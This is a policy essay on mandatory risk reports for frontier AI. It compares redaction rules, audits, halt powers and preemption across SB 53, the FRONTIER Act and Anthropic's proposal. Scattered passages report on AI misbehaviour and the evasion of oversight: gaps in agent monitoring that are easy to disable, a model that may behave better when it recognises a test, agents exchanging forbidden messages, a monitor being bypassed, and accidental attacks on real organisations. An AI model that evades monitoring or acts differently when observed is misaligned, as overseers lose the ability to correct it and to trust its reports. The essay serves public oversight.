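A report can be false, incomplete or vague, or it can be accurate but have no effect because nobody with the power to respond reads it. In Larkfield's latest published trial, 12 of 60 novices completed a laboratory planning exercise with Pro. Suppose that in November the company gives 60 new novices better training in using the model, and 26 of them succeed. The December report could then fail in any of these four ways.

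| Problem | What the December report contains | Main legal remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False | "No later trial gave a higher result." | a ban on false statements, backed by fines |
| Incomplete | the earlier trial only | limits on redaction, a reviewer who can see internal records, protection for whistleblowers |
| Vague | "Pro gives novices limited help." | rules on what a report must contain, and a published review of its reasoning |
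| True but unread | both trials, on page 140 | none |

Fines don't work well against vagueness, because nobody can prove that "limited" is false. An agency has to require the results themselves.

None of the American texts requires an official to respond to a public report. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would require the Under Secretary to review every incident report and internal-use summary that a developer sends, but not to act on them. A deadline for a short public reply would help, but only if the agency has enough staff to write one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said the June draft is "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

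### What a developer may remove

California's SB 53, the federal FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all let developers redact much the same information from public documents, including trade secrets, details that would endanger security or public safety, and information protected by other laws. They differ on what developers must do when they redact. SB 53 requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years. The FRONTIER Act adds a requirement to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Anthropic's proposal would have developers note the nature of a redaction and show the full report to an outside evaluator, but doesn't expressly require them to send it to the agency. The FRONTIER Act's rule is better because officials can't judge a redaction without seeing the removed text.

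Redactions for safety are often easy to defend. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring of AI agents has gaps and that there are simple ways to disable it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Otherwise, a future model could learn from the public report how to switch off its own monitor.

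Trade secrets are harder, because almost any fact about how a company trains its models has commercial value. On 5 November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided what to remove.

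The FRONTIER Act has an appeal process for redactions in licensed verifiers' reports. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to decide within 30 days whether a redaction is too broad. Outside researchers couldn't ask, and the process doesn't cover safety frameworks, system cards or yearly audits.

### Judging text the public can't see

METR applied its method for judging redactions to Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a separate document from the company's wider risk report that month. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were right, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

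Anthropic had removed five passages. METR thought that publishing them would do the company some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

A reviewer can say whether a redaction matters without disclosing the redacted text. Suppose Larkfield removes two passages about training costs and one about a flaw in its monitoring of Next. The reviewer could write, "The passages on cost don't affect our view, but the passage on monitoring is the main reason we think the risk is higher than Larkfield does." Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would comment on whether redactions are appropriate and material, and a law could require a statement like this for each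 redaction.

That still doesn't cover anything the developer left out of the report. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it had no specific redactions to judge. But the section relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring results and a staff survey, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

### Audits, reviews and verdicts

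A compliance auditor checks whether Larkfield ran the power-grid test that its framework promises, but does not assess the quality of the test. Someone reviewing the risk report's reasoning checks whether the test result supports Larkfield's claim that the risk is low. A verifier with authority to judge the risk decides whether that risk is acceptable.

| Check | Question | Applies to | How often |
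|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 1 January 2028 | Did the developer follow its framework? | large developers | yearly |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Did it substantially follow its framework, and how good are its internal controls? | large developers | yearly |
| Anthropic's evaluator review | Is the risk report informative and well reasoned, and does the evaluator agree with it? | all covered developers | "regularly" |
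| FRONTIER Act verification | Do the safeguards keep the risk acceptable? | very large developers | at least every six months |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to the National Law Review (2026). Developers will publish redacted summaries and send the full reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Only the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would decide whether a risk is acceptable, using the bill's comparison of benefits and risks. If a verifier recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. A verifier that learned its approval was no longer valid would have to report this within seven days.

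Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would give their own assessment of each risk but wouldn't have to say whether the public should accept it. The company's voluntary policy is weaker. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that it commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review of the risk report. After the August report came out, thezvi noted that the Trust hadn't done so.

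### What METR found at Anthropic

METR took three weeks to review the sabotage report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because the model recognised them, and found little evidence on the limits of what the model could do. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

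The second disagreement was mostly about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could, but five had given a more optimistic answer before Anthropic contacted them to clarify. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their minds but worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

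METR looked at the survey again for its review of the automated research section, which took from 6 March to 27 April, and learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) more accurately reports that, after the follow-up, 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one didn't answer directly. "Below 50%" was the lowest answer on offer, so all 15 could have thought the chance was 40%.

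Despite the error, METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research in months of public use. A compliance audit would probably have missed the error, because a developer can miscount a survey answer without breaking its safety framework. METR's own earlier review missed it too, so one short review isn't enough to show that a report is accurate.

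Questions from outside reviewers can also change what a company does. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that METR's questions about an earlier report had revealed some issues and sped up changes in its practices. METR had also interviewed an employee to verify many of the company's claims.

Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either 2026 review but didn't. It also let METR announce that the reviews were under way, so failing to publish one would have looked suspicious. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work. METR is also investigating Anthropic's accidental attacks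 on real organisations during cybersecurity tests, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information.

METR had much less time at OpenAI. It spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's account of that work, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers a legal right to access the records and staff they reasonably need, and would require verifiers to disclose any material limit on their access.

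### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could pay its auditor as long as the fee didn't depend on the result and neither had a financial interest in the other. But if Larkfield pays an auditor $2 million a year, the auditor could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

METR avoids this problem by refusing payment. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give METR access to their models and tokens to run them, which it uses in its research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could withdraw both.

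Developers could also look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose each of five qualified evaluators has an independent 30% chance of agreeing with Larkfield that the risk is low. If Larkfield can learn the views of all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If an agency assigns an evaluator at random, the chance that it agrees is 30%.

Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or with public money, and making their staff wait before taking jobs at AI companies. An experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence for some of these ideas. A central fund paid the auditors, who worked at randomly assigned factories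 and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment would work by itself.

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licences. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct.

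Random assignment would need several competent evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that the field isn't mature yet. Using more evaluators would also give more people access to secrets. The Washington Examiner quotes the industry group NetChoice as complaining that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Under the July bill, developers can require reviewers to do the yearly audit on the developer's premises and can restrict their note-taking, which answers much of that complaint.

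### A missing trial

Suppose a manager at Larkfield decides that the November trial was only preliminary, so the December report gives only the earlier result. Every sentence in the report is true, but it leaves out an increase in successes with Pro. Four of 60 novices succeeded with search engines. Pro added eight successes to that number in the earlier trial and 22 in November. If the risk of an attack rises in proportion, Larkfield's estimate should go from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 900. The company had also written that it would revise its estimate if more than 20 novices succeeded.

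Redaction rules don't help, because the trial was never in the report, so even an evaluator with the unredacted version wouldn't find it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator could ask whether Larkfield had run any other trials, and Larkfield would have to disclose this one, refuse to answer or lie. A law shouldn't depend on the evaluator thinking to ask. It could require developers to give evaluators a confidential list of every relevant test in the period, including unfinished ones.

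| Text | False-statement ban covers | Whistleblower protection | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | catastrophic risk, and whether the developer follows its framework | employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois | the same subjects, from 2027 | anonymous internal channels and a ban on retaliation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
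| FRONTIER Act | reports at release and a few other filings | no section | $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's proposal | the framework, evaluations and required disclosures | employees and contractors | no figure, but rises with repeat violations and worldwide revenue |

Anthropic's wording deals with the omission best. It bans "materially misleading" statements, and a report without the November trial doesn't give the "representative picture" that the proposal requires. California also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield would argue that it honestly thought the trial was preliminary, but that would be hard to believe because it had already named 20 successes as a reason to revise.

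The FRONTIER Act would ban developers from knowingly giving a false impression in a report at release. The ban wouldn't cover the omission, because Larkfield last updated Pro in August, before the trial, and the Act doesn't require a public risk report in December.

Anthropic proposes that developers certify each year that they have followed their safety framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Larkfield could truthfully certify this unless its framework promised to report every trial. A better certificate, signed by a named officer, would also state that the risk report omits nothing material. Chief executives of American public companies already sign something similar for their financial reports.

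The person who ran an omitted trial may be the only one willing to reveal it. SB 53's protections apply only to certain employees, so they don't cover her if she works for an outside testing company. Anthropic's proposal would protect contractors and ban contracts that stop them from reporting to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act would let her submit a confidential report about a critical safety incident, but an omitted trial isn't one, and the Act wouldn't protect her from retaliation.

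California's maximum fine of $1 million is about half a day's revenue for Larkfield, which earned $700 million from AI last year. A daily fine would matter much more. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could be fined up to $180 million if it left a similar omission in a system card uncorrected for 180 days and a court treated each day as a new violation. Anthropic's proposal would make fines rise with revenue, but its list of punishable failures omits not publishing a risk report and not publishing a system card. A legislature that copied the proposal should add both to the list.

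### Government tests before release

Some members of Congress want the government to test models itself. MeriTalk reports that Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment.

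President Trump's executive order of 2 June also allows the government up to 30 days of access if the developer agrees. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

Government testers could use classified knowledge of real attacks, and the developer couldn't pick lenient ones. But they wouldn't have found Larkfield's November trial, because it took place after release. MeriTalk's description of the review also doesn't mention loss of control. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, so an understaffed agency would mostly delay releases without making them safer.

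### Who can halt a model

SB 53 has fines but no power to halt a model. The proposals that include one differ most in who makes the decision.

| Proposal | Grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | imminent catastrophic risk | the Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's June options | missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | an agency, or a court at the agency's request |
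| Anthropic's draft bill | a foreseeable, near-term risk of a listed catastrophe | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | a system capable of catastrophic harm | the Department of Homeland Security |

Anthropic's June options and its draft bill would give the government very different powers to block models. Under the June options, an agency might be able to stop Larkfield from releasing new models because it had failed to publish a risk report. According to Baker Botts, the draft bill would let the Commerce Department act only on a near-term catastrophe, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

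Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without a judge's approval, and in an emergency without warning the developer. If Larkfield received an order on 1 June, it would have until 11 June to request a hearing before the Secretary or an official the Secretary chose. The order would expire by 16 July at the latest. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order after making new findings. Larkfield could challenge the final order in court, but until that order was issued, a judge could consider only constitutional claims. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could face up to ten years in prison.

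The Secretary's power may also be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a risk is "present" today even if the disaster is unlikely and years away. The definition should require that the disaster itself could happen soon.

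Requiring a judge's approval first would make political misuse harder, but a model already attacking other companies' systems could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared the case. One of Anthropic's June options is a sensible compromise. An emergency restriction would start at once and end after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a ten-day limit, Larkfield would get a hearing before a judge by 11 June, about five weeks earlier than it might under the FRONTIER Act.

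## The argument for making the documents compulsory

Anthropic publishes risk reports without a law that requires them, so the case for a law depends on what compulsion would add. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers know things about severe risks that outsiders don't.
2. Voluntary publication is unreliable.
3. Compulsory reports would be accurate and informative.
4. Someone would act on them.
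5. The gain would exceed the cost.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. A reader who gives each one an independent 80% chance should give all five together only about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises aren't fully independent, because people are more likely to act on accurate reports, but finding each one plausible still isn't enough to accept the argument.

### What developers know

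After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. Later events support this finding. OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging forbidden messages in late May 2026, almost two months before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

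Outsiders can test a released model themselves, sometimes better than the developer does. AISI, for example, got past OpenAI's monitor in about ten hours. But outsiders can't test Next, which never leaves Larkfield, or see how often Pro's filters fail in ordinary use.

A harder problem for the argument is that the company may not know the facts either. Anthropic wrote its February risk report without checking whether a filter the report relied on was running on all platforms, and on some it wasn't. Companies can't disclose what they haven't looked for, so a law has to make them investigate particular risks as well as publish what they find.

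### Would companies publish anyway?

Economists have a theory of why voluntary disclosure might work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers who know a seller has evidence will treat silence as bad news. Suppose five developers have risk scores from 1 (safest) to 5, and customers assume that a silent company has the average score of 3. The companies scoring 1 and 2 publish to show they are safer. The average for the other three is now 4, so the company scoring 3 publishes too. The company scoring 4 then does the same, and customers can infer the score of the only company still silent.

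This works only if customers care about the risk and know that the evidence exists. Most of the people an engineered virus would kill are not Larkfield's customers, and a bank choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay more for a model that is safer in this respect. Nobody outside Larkfield knows about its November trial, so nobody would notice that the December report leaves it out.

The industry's record also gives the theory little support, since several system cards have come late or not at all. Anthropic argued in 2025 that companies could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful, and that a law would prevent this. Anthropic has an interest in such a law, which would impose on its rivals a burden it already bears, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

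Making reports compulsory could make some of them worse. A company that now writes candidly might let its lawyers cut everything the law doesn't require, because each extra sentence could become evidence against it. Anthropic's August report, for example, admitted a mistake that nobody outside the company had noticed, and lawyers might cut an admission like that. A legislature could reduce this risk by waiving fines for honest mistakes that a company finds and promptly corrects.

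### Would the reports be accurate?

The US Toxics Release Inventory is one of the most studied disclosure laws. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report how much they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade.

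That fall probably overstates the law's effect, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the EPA started a voluntary reduction programme in 1991. Some of the decline was also in what factories reported rather than what they released. Lori Bennear, who studied Massachusetts, estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported decline there could have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Such a factory disappears from the data even if it still releases almost as much as before.

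Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the figures against the EPA's own air monitors in 2006. Large drops in reported emissions didn't always match what the monitors measured. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also didn't follow the pattern that genuine measurements usually show, in which numbers beginning with 1 are the most common. This suggests that some factories were guessing or misreporting.

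The same problems could be worse for AI. A developer could train a model with just under 10²⁶ operations. De Marchi and Hamilton could compare reported pounds of lead with measurements of the air, but no monitor can independently check an estimate of residual risk such as Larkfield's 1 in 2,500.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because it also requires companies to judge risks that are hard to measure. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to children, elections and fundamental rights. They must also pay for an independent audit. The companies published their first reports in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and found that platforms wrote mostly about harmful posts by users and much less about their own designs, such as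 the systems that recommend posts. The reports also contained little data on whether safeguards worked.

These groups want stricter enforcement, and later reports may be better. But the first reports were vague on the points that mattered most, even though the law required outside audits and carried large fines. An AI law that required only "an assessment" would probably get similar results.

A weak report can also do harm if people trust it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes the California report's warning about tobacco companies, which distorted what the public understood despite the available evidence. Suppose a hospital stops doing its own checks on Pro because a report "required by federal law" rates the risk as low. If the rating is wrong, the law has made the hospital less safe. Putting an outside reviewer's verdict on the first page, with a notice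 that no agency has approved the rating, would help.

### Would anyone act on them?

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. For it to work, lawmakers have to ask for the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and readers have to find it, understand it and use it well. People facing a mortgage contract or a medical consent form rarely do all three. In 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

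Few of Pro's customers will read a 186-page risk report either. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticise disclosures meant to help ordinary people make choices, whereas a risk report needs only a few expert readers with some influence. The toxics inventory had such readers. Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first published its data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This evidence is only suggestive, because those companies may have had more emissions that were cheap to cut.

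Drinking water is a better test. A 1996 law made American water suppliers report contaminants to their customers every year, and larger suppliers had to mail the reports. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing those that had to mail their reports with those that didn't. They estimated that having to mail reports cut violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Publication can therefore change what an organisation does. But a water supplier can measure a contaminant against a legal limit, and AI has no equivalent.

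In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act because TikTok hadn't first assessed the risks, including addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Because the law required an assessment, officials could intervene without first proving that the app had harmed a particular child.

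| | Toxics inventory | Digital Services Act | AI risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | quantities of chemicals | judgments about harm to society | test results and judgments about rare disasters |
| What outsiders can check | air near some factories | public posts and some platform data | models on sale, but not internal ones |
| How easily readers can compare companies | easily, for the same chemical | with difficulty | with difficulty, unless companies run the same tests |
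| Who can respond | investors, neighbours, regulators | the Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | investors, researchers, and officials if the law gives them powers |

Reports that Mythos could find thousands of software flaws also led the White House to consider government review of models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. The executive order that followed in June left participation voluntary, but on 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Officials may therefore act quickly on alarming information, but in ways nobody could have predicted from the law.

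#### The criticism that disclosure is too weak

ARI thinks SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard because it doesn't require a company to reduce a risk it has found. If Larkfield estimated a 1 in 50 chance of a catastrophe and kept selling Pro, it would comply with SB 53 as long as it reported the estimate honestly and its own framework didn't forbid the sale. ARI also objects that the law lacks systematic verification, a minimum standard and emergency powers. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

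Supporters of disclosure can argue that policymakers need evidence before they regulate further. Anthropic argued in 2025 that published frameworks and system cards would help policymakers decide whether more regulation was warranted. Modest laws are also easier to pass. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those close to what companies already do have become law. California's legislature added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

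ARI's criticism of SB 53 is correct, but it is a reason to add powers alongside the reports, since an agency can't order a company to fix a danger it doesn't know about. The FRONTIER Act would add several of the powers ARI wanted. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the bill with reservations.

### What compulsion would cost

Much of the cost of reporting is the same whatever a company's size, so smaller companies spend a larger share of their revenue on it. Suppose the tests, the documents and the outside evaluator cost $20 million a year. That is 40% of revenue for a start-up that earns $50 million, 2.9% of Larkfield's AI revenue of $700 million, and 0.1% for a company that earns $20 billion. American accounting rules have had the same effect. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that public companies worth $75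 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth over $1 billion.

A revenue threshold exempts start-ups but not a challenger that has just crossed it. In 2025, Anthropic suggested $100 million as an example of a cutoff. Its 2026 proposal raised this to $500 million in AI revenue, which exempts more of its smaller rivals.

The largest companies also help write the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. A rule modelled on their existing practice costs them little, while a rival with a cheaper and equally safe method may have to copy theirs. This is a good reason to let developers choose their methods and to phase in the duties. The objection is much weaker against mandatory reports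 than it would be against a licence to operate, because a new company can still sell its product while it learns to write the reports.

Redaction can protect the details of a company's methods, but the test result itself can be valuable to competitors and spies. If Larkfield reports that Pro can design a working chemical process, competitors learn that this is possible, and spies learn which weights to steal. Developers abroad can read American reports without having to publish any of their own. A law can limit the damage by requiring developers to report how much a model helps, but not how they achieved it.

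#### How much safer the reports would have to make people

Larkfield put the chance of a biological attack at 1 in 2,500 over six months, or about 1 in 1,250 a year. Suppose such an attack would kill 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is

$10 billion ÷ 1,250 = $8 million a year

Even if the reports eliminated this risk, they wouldn't be worth $20 million a year. But if the attack would kill a million people, the expected loss is $8 billion a year, and the reports would be worth their cost if they cut the risk by 0.25%. Someone who considers disasters on that scale impossible can therefore reasonably reject the reports on cost alone. The calculation leaves out the other risks that the reports cover, and any benefit from learning that a danger is smaller than people feared.

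#### Rules written too early

Anthropic warned in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive. Leaving the choice of tests to an agency answers most of this objection. ARI adds that Congress can take years to amend a law even when there is general agreement, so the agency also needs authority to update who must report and what their reports must include.

The White House has opposed even a modest bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February, according to Broadband Breakfast, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".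 The bill died in the Senate.

The administration argues more broadly, according to CSIS, that burdensome regulation would hold American companies back in a race against China. Fifty conflicting sets of state rules could well do that. But HB 286's safety duties would have added little to companies' costs, because they largely repeated what California already required of the same companies. The bill's child protection plan was a new requirement.

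### When a state may compel a company to publish its views

A court could also strike down the law. The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are more lenient when the government requires companies to disclose commercial facts, such as the number of calories in a meal. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Outside commercial speech, a law that dictates what a company must talk about usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

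California lost such a case in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they moderated such posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies reveal their opinions on contentious political issues. The court suggested that a narrower law could have required companies to disclose whether they moderated certain categories without having to define them. California agreed in 2025 to stop enforcing the disputed parts.

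Sending the reports only to officials might not solve the problem. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a duty to assess whether online services could expose children to harmful content, even though companies had to give the assessments to the state only if it asked for them. But the court indicated that requiring a company to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be lawful.

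An assessment of weapons risk is easier to defend than one of content moderation, because experiments can provide evidence on physical questions such as whether Pro helps a novice grow a virus. What counts as hate speech is partly a moral and political question, which experiments cannot settle. However, a risk report contains several kinds of statement, and a court might treat them differently.

| What the law makes Larkfield publish | Probable difficulty in court |
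|---|---|
| Four of 60 novices succeeded without Pro and 12 of 60 with it | low, because this is a measurement |
| Larkfield's own rating of the remaining risk | uncertain, because this is a judgment on a disputed subject |
| A warning in the state's words that Pro endangers the public | high, if experts disagree about the danger |
| Larkfield's definition of disinformation and how often Pro spreads it | high, because this is close to *X Corp.* |

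Larkfield's lawyers could argue that Pro's answers are themselves speech, so the state is asking the company to judge the harm that speech might do. That argument is strongest for manipulation and weakest for a model that breaks into a computer system by itself. For biological weapons, the state could reply that the harm comes from a weapon and that preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest. The state would still have to show that it couldn't protect the public with a narrower rule, such as one requiring only test results.

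Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to describe the main risks to their business, which also requires judgment. But courts haven't always allowed such requirements. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that required companies to report their climate-related financial risks, while leaving in place another that required emissions figures. A temporary order is weak evidence of how the court would ultimately rule, but this one is consistent with treating judgments differently from measurements. A legislature should therefore put test results and risk ratings in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

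### A floor or a ceiling for state laws

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would set a ceiling in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States couldn't "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. Her office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

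Section 9 would stop New York from requiring a public risk report every six months, although the bill doesn't require one either. But the section doesn't list safeguards, so on the plain wording a state could still forbid a developer to release a model with poorly protected weights. It also shields every company that builds an AI model, including those below the bill's compute threshold. A developer that had trained only a small distilled model might therefore not have to submit a catastrophic risk report to anyone.

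Section 9 also has no start date of its own, so California might lose the power to enforce its framework rules a year before the federal ones applied. California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't "new", but that would contradict the purpose Trahan's office has given for the clause.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that Larkfield sells the same Pro in every state and shouldn't have to describe it in 50 different ways. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said conflicting state rules are particularly expensive for smaller businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.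 The estimate also covers all kinds of AI laws, while the state laws on frontier safety are few and mostly copied from one another, so it provides little evidence about the cost of letting those laws stand.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with a weak federal one and then fail to update it. The June draft, which would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build models, drew the fiercest criticism. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. The July bill covers much less, and Lori Trahan's office reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge now supports it because of that change.

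PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported in November that the National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and states to keep control over how people use AI. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This partial agreement supports a strong federal law but doesn't settle whether states should lose their own laws before the federal one works.

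Under Trahan's November summary, Section 9 would set a federal minimum and override only weaker state laws. Rep. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal maximum and is drafting his own bill with a minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). With a federal minimum, companies would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. For example, California's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the federal bill's 72 hours when people are in imminent danger, but longer otherwise.

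Congress could solve this by comparing individual duties instead of whole laws. California would keep its 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger, and the federal 72-hour deadline would replace its 15-day deadline for other incidents. State duties would lapse only once the matching federal duty was in force, which would close the one-year gap. Larkfield could also send one report to every government, with a short annex for anything a state wanted to add.
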